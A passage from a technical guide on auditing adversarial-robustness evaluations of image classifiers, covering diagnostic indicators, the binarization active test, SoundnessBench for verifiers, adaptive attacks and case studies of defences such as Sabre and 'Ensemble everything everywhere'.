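| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

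The incomplete-optimisation indicator uses the lowest loss found so far, so a temporary rise in the loss doesn't affect it. Suppose the lowest loss starts at 2.0, reaches 0.5 ten steps before the end, and finishes at 0.2. The last ten steps contributed 0.3 of the total improvement of 1.8, or 17%, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

The order of the checks saves computation. Before running the full attack, the evaluator tests ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. If either indicator fires on even one image, the evaluator applies the fix before running the full attack, which would otherwise be wasted. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images with the appropriate fixes. If none of these indicators fires but the attack still fails, the evaluator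 runs it without a budget on ten images as a last check.

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the image from the final step even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. In one evaluation that they repeated, this affected 23 of 100 images. The error raises the model's reported accuracy just as real robustness would.

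For the models studied, any threshold for unstable predictions from 10% to 30% would have given the same result as the 10% used. The average variation was 41% and 100% for the two defences with noisy losses, and no more than about 3% for the rest. However, the threshold was chosen using the same models on which the method was then demonstrated, so the variation for a new defence could fall between those of the two groups.

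### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues tried the procedure on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They knew that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so they were testing whether the indicators could have exposed the errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the original attack, two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and the repaired attack. For JPEG compression, every attack except the repaired one is a transfer attack.

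| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | AutoAttack, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient vanishes numerically | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Loss jumps between nearby images | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Loss changes at each run | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
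| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps too small | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignores the compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Steps too small | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that its softmax output saturates. The unavailable-gradients indicator fired on this defense. Switching the attack from the softmax probabilities to the logits was enough to reduce accuracy from 95% to 1%.

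k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps. Four indicators fired: unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation and unconstrained attack failure. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, ran for more steps and returned the best image it found. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still fired on some images after the repairs, so even the 9% is probably too high.

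In the original attacks on Turning a Weakness into a Strength and Deep Neural Rejection, PGD moved in proportion to the gradient instead of using only its sign. The gradients were small, so the attack hardly moved. The choice of loss also matters because both defences try to detect adversarial examples. No single loss worked well against every defence. With the DLR loss, Deep Neural Rejection kept 20% accuracy because the logits were almost equal, which made the denominator of the loss tiny. With the cross-entropy loss, it kept only 2%, slightly less than under the repaired attack. Against defensive distillation, the cross-entropy attack was useless, while DLR succeeded on every image.

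The indicators don't fire on every model. None fired for an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0% under attack, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. Pintor and colleagues also tested the indicators on malware detectors. For MalConv, a network that detects malicious Windows programs, they found an unusable gradient and silent success on 12% of the files. No indicator fired for a linear detector of malicious Android apps, whose accuracy fell to 58% when the attacker could add 5 items to an app and to 0% with 25.

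These results show that the indicators recognise known faults, and that fixing those faults makes attacks much stronger. The results are weaker evidence that the indicators would catch unfamiliar faults. Pintor and colleagues compare the procedure to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. Two of the fixes need human judgement, since nobody has an automatic way to design a loss that handles every part of a new defence.

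### Six well-regarded models that fail a check

Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR attacks on six published defences, five of them from RobustBench. Only the unconstrained-attack indicator fired, and it fired for all six models because the attacks failed on some images even without a budget. On the five models by Carmon, Sehwag, Wu, Ding, Rebuffi and their respective colleagues, each attack failed on two to five of the ten images. On the model by Stutz and colleagues, both attacks failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

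One of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list is that attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such a failure proves that the attacks missed an adversarial example, but it does not show that they missed one within the budget of 8 used for the published scores.

Removing the budget doesn't change the number or size of the attack's steps, so the indicator can also fire because the attack may be unable to move far enough. The original attack on ensemble diversity took ten steps of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.03. This was already below the ordinary budget of 0.031, so removing the budget made no difference. The attack on the adversarially trained network that passed the check took 100 steps of 0.03, enough to cross the whole brightness range three times.

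The attacks used by Pintor and colleagues probably caused the failures they saw on three of the six models, those by Carmon, Wu and Sehwag and their colleagues. These models' scores at a budget of 8 may be close to correct. Gomes found that PGD without a budget reduced all three models' accuracy to 0%, so their gradients can lead an attack to distant adversarial examples. With a budget of 8, AutoAttack left accuracy at most 4 points lower than PGD did, and the gradient-free attack SPSA was weaker than PGD on all three.

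Gomes did not test the other three. The model by Stutz and colleagues deserves the most suspicion, because it kept 90% accuracy at a budget of 8 under both attacks. None of the other five came within 25 points of that, and the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2026 reached only 75.28%. For a result like this, an evaluator should first give the unconstrained attack enough steps to cross the whole brightness range. If the attack still fails, the evaluator should change the loss next.

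## How can an attack be tested on a model known to be vulnerable?

The checks on results tables and attack paths look for particular faults, so an attack with an unfamiliar fault can pass all of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "active test" of the attack itself. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if it would have found an adversarial example had one existed. The test alters the defended model so that one certainly exists, then runs the same attack again. If the attack fails on the altered model, its failure on the original is weak evidence of robustness.

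They compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to an error on one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence have usually had to break it, which can be much harder. Like an error in a proof, a failed active test removes the support for the claim but leaves open whether the model is robust. The test works with any attack, including those that use no gradients, because the evaluator records only whether the attack succeeds.

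### Building the altered model

The main version of the test, called the binarization test, relies on a structure that most classifiers share. All the layers except the last, together called the feature extractor, turn the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias. The binarization test keeps the feature extractor and replaces the last layer with a new one that has only two categories. Rounding, random resizing and denoising happen before the last layer, so they still obstruct the attack as they did in the original model.

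The evaluator repeats these steps for each test image:

1. Draw random "inner" points, which are copies of the image with changes no larger than 95% of the budget, and add the image itself. For most defences, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 999.
2. Draw one or more "edge" points, which use the whole budget. They usually drew one, at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value changes by the full amount.
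3. Compute the features of all these points.
4. Train the new last layer to put the inner points in category 0 and the edge points in category 1. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
5. Rescale the layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's.
6. Run the original attack, with its original settings, from the unaltered image. It succeeds if it finds an allowed image in category 1.
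7. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, and check whether any of them lands in category 1.

Step 4 guarantees that the edge point is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and in category 1, while the unaltered image is in category 0. Step 5 matters because very large or very small logits can by themselves make an attack fail, as in the saturated ballot-paper classifiers. A new layer with a different range could remove that problem or introduce it.

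The toy model that rounds each pixel to one decimal place shows how the test exposes a weak attack. Its features are the rounded pixels, the image is (0.50, 0.40) and the budget is 0.06. For simplicity, the inner points stay within 0.048 of the image, so they all round to (0.5, 0.4). The edge point is the corner (0.44, 0.46), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5). A last layer that subtracts the first feature from the second gives −0.1 for every inner point and +0.1 for the edge point, so a threshold of zero separates them.

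As before, PGD computes a gradient of zero and never moves, so it fails the test. BPDA reaches (0.44, 0.46), which is in category 1, so it passes.

### Scoring the attack

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The results below are invented and cover six images, one of which the new layer could not separate.

| Image | Original attack | Random search | Repaired attack |
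|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found | Missed | Found |
| B | Missed | Missed | Found |
| C | Missed | Found | Found |
| D | Found | Missed | Found |
| E | Missed | Missed | Found |
| F | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |

The original attack scores 0.40 (2/5) and fails the test. Random search scores 0.20, but its success on image C is itself a warning sign because the original attack missed that image. The repaired attack scores 1.00, far above random search, and passes.

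The altered models also allow an exact calculation of obscurity, which is normally impossible. Each one has an adversarial example for its image, so the adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss is 100%. The surrogate risk is the test score, 40%, so the obscurity to the original attack is 60 percentage points. This figure applies only to the altered models, and the original model's obscurity may be higher or lower.

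### Results for 13 published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and mostly the usual budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Other researchers had already broken 11 of these defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. For each defence, they could therefore test both the attack from the original evaluation and a stronger one that had lowered the defence's robust accuracy by at least 12%.

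| Original attack | Stronger attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | k-Winners-Take-All, thermometer encoding, error-correcting output codes, class prototypes, teacher-guided training, two detectors |
| Failed | Failed | Mixup inference, Adversarial Interpolation, a method that spreads out the categories' features, a honeypot detector |
| Passed | Passed | Feature Scatter, EMPIR |

Eleven of the 13 original attacks fell below the pass mark. The lowest score the paper reports in its text is 0.04, for the attack Sarkar and colleagues used with teacher-guided training, their defence, which nobody had yet broken. The attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one.

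That score led Zimmermann and colleagues to examine the code, where they found an error in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread. These statistics should stay fixed in ordinary use, but the evaluation code let them change, so the model behaved differently during the attack. They froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.00, and robust accuracy on the original defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

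Four of the stronger attacks also failed the test, although they had done serious damage to the defences. A failing score therefore means that a better attack probably exists, not that the attack tested is useless. The researchers who devised the stronger attack on mixup inference had noted that it could be improved. Two of the other attacks came from AutoAttack, and nobody had adapted them to the defences.

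The test caught most of the flawed evaluations. But all 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the study cannot show how often a sound evaluation of a robust model would fail the test. Zimmermann and colleagues also adjusted the test's difficulty on the same defences they used to demonstrate it, so its success rate on new defences could be lower.

### Models with detectors

Three of the defences use detectors, so the planted example must get past the detector as well as fool the classifier. In the regular test, the evaluator redraws each edge point until the detector accepts it and leaves the detector unchanged.

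Some attacks also need reference images from another category that the detector accepts, and they try to give the altered image similar features. The evaluator supplies these reference images by sampling accepted points well outside the budget, at 1.75 times its size in the experiments, and trains the new last layer to put them in category 1 as well.

An attack that ignores the detector can still pass the regular test, because the designers tuned the detector for the original classification problem and it may reject few of the images that arise in the new one. The inverted test is designed to catch such an attack. The evaluator plants an edge point that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an image that the original detector would reject. An attack that ignores the detector will probably produce images that the original detector accepts, which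 now count as failures. A sound attack should pass both tests, and Zimmermann and colleagues count the lower of the two scores.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the detector's condition, so it keeps rejected points in the regular test. Anyone implementing the method should follow the written description instead.

ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues, shows the value of running both tests. The original attack, which targeted only the classifier, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while matching the features of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%, with the detector set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

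### Setting the difficulty

A test that random search can pass reveals little about an attack. In the toy example, an altered image is in category 1 if the first pixel is below 0.45 and the second is above 0.45. Such images make up 1/144 of the allowed region, so 100 random samples would include at least one about half the time.

The evaluator can make the test harder by drawing more inner points, since the new layer then has to put more of the region in category 0. Drawing more edge points makes the test easier, because each one is another adversarial example to find. The evaluator can also change the new layer's bias to move the border between the two categories. Many positions separate the training points perfectly, and the closer the border is to the edge point, the fewer images count as adversarial.

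A setting called κ controls where the border lies between the closest inner point and the edge point. Suppose the new layer gives the inner point a score of 2 and the edge point a score of 10. With κ at 0.5, the border is halfway between them, at 6. With κ at 0.999, the value used in the experiments, the border is at 9.992, so an attack has to match the edge point's score almost exactly. The paper's appendix defines κ so that 0.999 would put the border next to the inner point, but the main text and plotted results fit the definition used here, which makes the attack harder.

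Zimmermann and colleagues varied κ for the defence that spreads out the categories' features and compared three attacks on it. The original PGD attack left the defence with 32.32% robust accuracy, while AutoPGD and FAB, both from AutoAttack, left it with 8.16% and 0.71%. As the border moved towards the edge point, the scores of random search, PGD and AutoPGD fell, while FAB's score stayed at 1.00. At a suitable difficulty, the test therefore separated FAB, which nearly broke the defence completely, from the weaker attacks.

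A test can also be too hard. If the planted example occupies a smaller region than the original model's own adversarial examples, an attack that works well on the original model could fail the test. This may explain some of the failures among the four stronger attacks, although Zimmermann and colleagues think the attacks themselves were probably inadequate.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and making the test easier until the attack succeeds on almost every image. If no settings allow this, the attack has failed the test. If some do, the evaluator runs random search at the same settings and checks that it succeeds much less often than the attack. In their experiments, the researchers made this comparison stricter by giving random search 400 tries per image, half of them at corners of the allowed region, where the edge points also lie.

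With this procedure, a high score alone is weak evidence, because the evaluator has adjusted the test until the attack could pass. The evidence is the gap between the attack's success rate and that of random search. The paper sets no minimum for that gap, so an evaluator should report both rates and the settings. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, also chose the bias so that random search would not succeed trivially, and the original attack on that defence still found only 60% of the planted examples.

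### Two flawed evaluations that passed

EMPIR combines several networks that store numbers at different levels of precision. Its original attack scored a perfect 1.00, and the attack algorithm worked as intended, but the evaluation used it incorrectly. The code set the attack to move each image away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one. If the model classified a cat as a dog, the attack pushed the image away from "dog" and sometimes corrected the mistake. The evaluation then counted the image as a success for the defence.

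The binarization test cannot catch this error because the new classifier's answer on every unaltered image matches the correct label. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to an integration bug in software, where a component works alone but another part of the program calls it with the wrong input. A simple safeguard is to count every image that a deterministic model already gets wrong as a failure of the model, since making no change is within the budget.

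In the other flawed evaluation, of Feature Scatter, the original attack passed the binarization test, but random search also succeeded on more than 75% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues had already increased the number of inner points from 999 to 9,999 and could not reduce random search's success rate further. They suspect that far more inner points would make the test hard enough. Under their recommended procedure, an evaluator should treat this result as inconclusive, so of the two false passes, only EMPIR's would mislead someone who also checked random search.

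An attack can also change an image more than the test permits. In an earlier version of their work, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in several stages and measured the change at each stage from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image. The total change could therefore grow with every stage, and some changes were ten times the permitted size. The error made the defence look weaker than it was, until one of the defence's designers found it. An attack with this fault could get a high score in an active test unless the evaluator compares each final image with the original. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original defence.

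### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the attack can work through the model's feature extractor to find at least one adversarial example near most test images, so the defence does not stop the attack completely. A pass does not show that the attack would find every adversarial example in the original model. Zimmermann and colleagues present a pass as necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation.

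The new last layer can also make the test less representative of the original evaluation. If the original last layer hides weaknesses, replacing it may remove an obstacle to the attack, and matching the range of the logits only partly guards against this. Some attacks, such as those that use the DLR loss, must be modified to run on two categories, so the evaluator would be testing a slightly different attack from the original.

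The test best suits models that end in a single layer of weighted sums, but Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two other designs. Error-correcting output codes combine several last layers, so the researchers trained a new two-category version of each of those layers. The class-prototype defence compares an image's features with a fixed reference point for each category. For this defence, they used two reference points, one for the inner points and one for the edge points, and retrained the layer that maps features to the reference points.

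A nearest-neighbour classifier would need a similar change. It may be impossible to build a suitable test for a classifier that uses generative models to calculate how likely an image is under each category. Random behaviour can also prevent the perfect separation that the test needs, although this happened with only a few images, all with mixup inference. Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defences to develop their own active tests.

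A natural adversarial example exploits patterns that the whole network learned from its training data, whereas a planted one is a random corner of the allowed region that only the last layer has learned to treat differently. Both depend on the same feature extractor, so a zero or misleading gradient there obstructs the search for either. The test is therefore better at detecting a blocked attack than at estimating what share of natural weaknesses an attack would miss.

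### Weaknesses planted to stay hidden

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) plants adversarial examples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. It uses them to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Certificates are based on these proofs, so an error in a verifier can produce a false guarantee. The planted examples need to be hard to find because verifiers usually run a quick attack before attempting a proof, and an easily found example would end the test at that stage.

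Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data, with ten planted examples in each. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify each planted example by a narrow margin, because a wide margin made the example easier to find. The other part was adversarial training, which removed the examples that PGD could find. The adversarial training used the altered inputs from the last 300 passes through the data to stop old weaknesses from returning.

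Of the 260 planted examples, 206 survived both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted examples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from an input that the network classified correctly. These distances are less than 0.4% of the budgets, which were 0.5 and 0.2.

These networks are obscured to AutoAttack, although they use ordinary layers without rounding or randomness. An attack could pass the binarization test on such a network and still miss an example in one of these tiny regions. The networks took at most 75 numbers as input and needed special training to hide the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how common such regions are in ordinary image classifiers.

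The hidden examples exposed errors in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. Each had wrongly certified some of the networks as robust around inputs that had a hidden example nearby. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same software library, which relied on a false assumption about average pooling, an operation that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

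An annual competition for verifiers has since adopted the idea. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated an error in the verifier. The following year's set, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), had 60 problems, some without a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and another verifier, Vibecheck, found 39, while the other five listed found between 0 and 14. The organisers penalised eight of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect, and one of α,β-CROWN's.

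The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, and this may have given its own tool an advantage, but Vibecheck came from a different group. Both results suggest that an extensive search can find many examples designed to evade PGD, at least in small networks.

The 2026 competition also included 100 problems built from logic puzzles with known answers, half with a counterexample and half without. Including both kinds can expose verifiers that wrongly claim a proof or wrongly report a counterexample. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems.

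Ladner and colleagues also report that the organisers now run every submitted counterexample through the network themselves and require it to obey the input limits exactly. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a counterexample could appear valid when none existed within the limits.

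## What would prove that a suspected model is obscured?

Finding adversarial examples that the original attack missed would prove that a suspected model is obscured. Warning signs, indicators and active tests can give an evaluator good reason to distrust a robustness score, but the score may still be right. For example, one of the ballot-paper classifiers had useless gradients, yet a better attack found no adversarial examples for it at a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale).

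These examples give a lower bound on how obscured the model is to the original attack. The evaluator does not have to explain why that attack failed or why the better one worked.

An altered image counts as proof if it meets these conditions:

- Every pixel is within the budget of the original image.
- The complete defence gets the image wrong, including any preprocessing step or detector.
- The original label still describes the picture.
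- If the model behaves randomly, it gets the altered image wrong clearly more often than the unaltered one.

The condition on random models is easy to overlook. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences, one of which classifies images with generative models and draws random numbers each time it runs. Trying a few thousand random changes per image brought its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. But the defence also had a 5–10% chance of misclassifying an unaltered image on any one run, so the drop in accuracy reveals little about the effect of the changes. The random errors are still a weakness if an attacker can resubmit images, but Tramèr and colleagues went on to look for changes that caused errors more reliably.

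### An order of escalation

An evaluator who suspects obscurity can strengthen the attack in stages, starting with the cheapest changes:

1. Run more steps from several random starting points.
2. Change the loss.
3. Search without gradients.
4. Average the gradient over the model's randomness, or over small random changes to the image.
5. Remove or replace the component that seems to cause the trouble, attack what is left, and try the resulting images on the complete defence.

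The evaluator should keep every adversarial example found along the way, because a later attack may miss some of them.

The first check is to run the attack with more steps and restarts, because this needs no new code. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, was originally tested with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarts alone often lower accuracy by 10% or more. But when they ran PGD on this defence for 400 steps, the loss swung up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance, so adding still more steps would be a poor use of computation.

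An attack can fail even if it optimises its loss perfectly. Suppose a detector rejects any image that the model classifies with unusual confidence. If the loss rewards confidence in a wrong answer, the detector will reject the image with the highest loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the original evaluations.

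Gradient-free search is worthwhile when the gradient is suspect, as it is after a rounding step. Even attacks that use only the model's final answer can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

Averaging, the standard remedy for randomness, also helps against a deterministic model whose loss is jagged. Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-Winners-Take-All in 100 steps, at each step estimating the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random changes. This reduced the plain version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

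The final stage is a transfer attack, which is stronger when the two models are more similar. Networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ greatly inside. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. A copy of the defence with one component removed is a much closer match. Removing a numerically unstable calculation from the outputs was enough to break one of the thirteen defences.

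### Why each defence needs its own attack

Tramèr and colleagues report that designers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied substantially below the published figures. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail, but they report results for every defence they selected.

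A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. *The Odds are Odd*, a detector published in 2019, shows why this can fail. The detector relies on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. It compares the margin m of the predicted category over each rival before and after adding noise, and rejects the image if

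m(x) − average of m(x + noise)

exceeds a threshold for any rival.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the detector rejects any image whose margin drops by more than 2 when noise is added. Noise might lower an ordinary image's margin from 6 to 5.5, a drop of 0.5, so the detector accepts it. PGD keeps strengthening the wrong answer and may reach a margin of 15, which noise lowers to 9, a drop of 6. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the border, where noise may lower a margin of 0.1 to −3, a drop of 3.1. Both drops exceed 2, so the detector catches both of these standard attacks.

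The detector's designers had also tried PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise, with little success. EOT keeps the wrong answer stable under noise, but PGD still drives the margin unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another category and searched for a small change that gave the attacked image the same logits as that ordinary image. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images, compared with the 71.4% detection rate its designers had claimed. When Tramèr and colleagues combined EOT with this objective, the detector caught none.

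Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques. They kept their attacks simpler than the ones in the original papers, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. They concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and that people cannot automate adaptive attacks. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second was based on the tools of 2020, and AI agents have since automated part of the work.

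### One defence, four releases

Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the Sabre paper contained impossible results. It reported 92.66% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, which is enough to turn every image grey. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

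These results showed that the attacks were failing somewhere, but the main claim was about much smaller budgets, so Carlini attacked the code at those budgets. Three times, the designers responded by changing the code. Carlini had to change only one line of the attack for each release. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

| Release | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy left |
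|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA replaced a gradient that already worked | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | The gradient of a rounding step pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | Unknown | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The second release contained a rounding function that its designers had written to be differentiable. For a scaled pixel value s, the code returns

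⌊s⌋ − c × s,

plus 1 when it rounds up. Here ⌊s⌋ is s rounded down to a whole number and c is a constant. Between jumps, ⌊s⌋ does not change, so the slope is −c. Real rounding rises with s overall, but the gradient reports that it falls, and an attack that follows the gradient moves away from the adversarial examples.

On handwritten digits, the second release rounded every pixel to pure black or white, which removes many small changes, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. An earlier paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against this rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre appeared to weaken the defense. Once Carlini switched to rounding to one decimal place, the attack succeeded on every image.

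Ordinary PGD raised the fourth release's accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps. This worked, though he offered only guesses about why. The altered images prove that the model is obscured, even without an explanation.

The proof applies only to the version the evaluator attacked. Sabre's designers told Carlini at one point that rounding was a necessary part of the defence, and at another that a release without it matched their original experiments. Designers can prevent such disputes by publishing the exact code and trained weights behind their reported results and leaving them unchanged.

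### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier meant to resist attack without adversarial training. It makes four copies of each CIFAR image at different resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly alters its contrast and colour, and stacks the copies into a single input. The inspiration was the human eye, which makes small involuntary movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

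The defence also collects predictions from layers throughout the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the outcome:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
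2. From the results for each category, subtract the highest value that any predictor gives it.
3. For each category, take the median across the predictors, or a fixed rank such as the third highest.

Suppose three predictors give cat and dog logits of (4, 2), (3, 2) and (0, 12), and the correct answer is "cat". An attack has fooled only the third predictor, but its dog logit is so high that a plain average gives 2.33 for cat and 5.33 for dog. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from both of its logits, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each category, which changes nothing because those values are already 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is "cat".

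Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. The 78% is higher than the 75.28% of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2026.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had more intuitive evidence. Simple gradient attacks on this classifier produced changes that resembled the attack's target category, whereas attacks on most classifiers produce changes that look like random noise to people. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model is robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

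Zhang and colleagues disputed the claim of robustness in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024; the results here come from the later, corrected version). They plotted the defence's loss around an image and found a jagged surface. In the active test, the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

CrossMax and the random changes can both make the loss jagged. In the example above, the final margin of cat over dog is 1, which is the second predictor's margin, so the gradient contains information about only that predictor. A small change to the image can put a different predictor in the middle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this switching as a strength because an attacker has to adapt each time the predictor changes, but it obstructs an evaluator in the same way.

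The jagged plot and the active test were only grounds for suspicion. A series of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 proved that the model was obscured. The last column shows how far each attack lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. This gap is a lower bound on the model's obscurity to AutoAttack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Lower bound on obscurity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
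| PGD | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| Transfer attack | 32.6% | 29.2 |
| EOT | 27.5% | 34.3 |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 50.5 |

AutoAttack did worse than the plain PGD it is meant to improve on, and a transfer attack did better than both, which is a warning sign. The defence adds fresh noise to every image, which is one of the features that make AutoAttack unreliable. The last row shows that an evaluator who stopped after EOT, a standard remedy, would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 16 points.

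AutoAttack's 61.8% is lower than the published 72% because Zhang and colleagues attacked a smaller model from the designers' public demonstration. Their results prove that this smaller model was obscured. They are also strong evidence that the larger version is obscured, because it works the same way, but they do not measure its robustness.

### Why meaningful-looking gradients did not imply robustness

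The hypothesis has some basis, since people can often recognise meaningful shapes in the gradients of robust models. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) explains this with the data manifold, roughly the set of images that look natural. The paper shows that if a model is more robust to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes from one natural image towards another, its gradient lies close to the manifold and looks meaningful. In the paper's experiments, this held for models trained adversarially, with random noise, or with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

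That explanation compares a model's robustness in two kinds of direction, so it concerns where the gradient points, but robustness also depends on how large the gradient is. Suppose a model's margin is 1, and that it falls at a rate of 50 for changes towards another natural image and 5 for changes away from natural images. The gradient is then within about 6 degrees of the manifold of natural images and will look meaningful, but a change of length 0.02 would cause an error. If the rates were 5 and 0.5, the gradient would point in the same direction, but the attacker would need a change ten times as long.

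The original paper also contains evidence that how an attack looks can come from how the attacker builds the change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan summed patterns at several resolutions to build changes, which they applied to ordinary pre-trained classifiers and to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The results again looked meaningful to people, although these models lacked the new classifier's defence. The new classifier's multi-resolution input could have the same effect on its gradients.

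A picture of the change one attack finds gives no information about the changes it missed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan came close to acknowledging this when they wrote that their results suggested noise-like adversarial examples were at least much harder to find. Such examples can be hard to find in an obscured model as well as in a robust one.

### When the attacker makes the mistake

In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the defence had almost no robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that this result depended on changes far larger than the budget allowed.

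This attack, mentioned earlier, ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's output. Fort measured maximum changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after the first four rounds. The limit after 20 rounds would be 160. One image Fort published had a change of 83, which is plainly visible.

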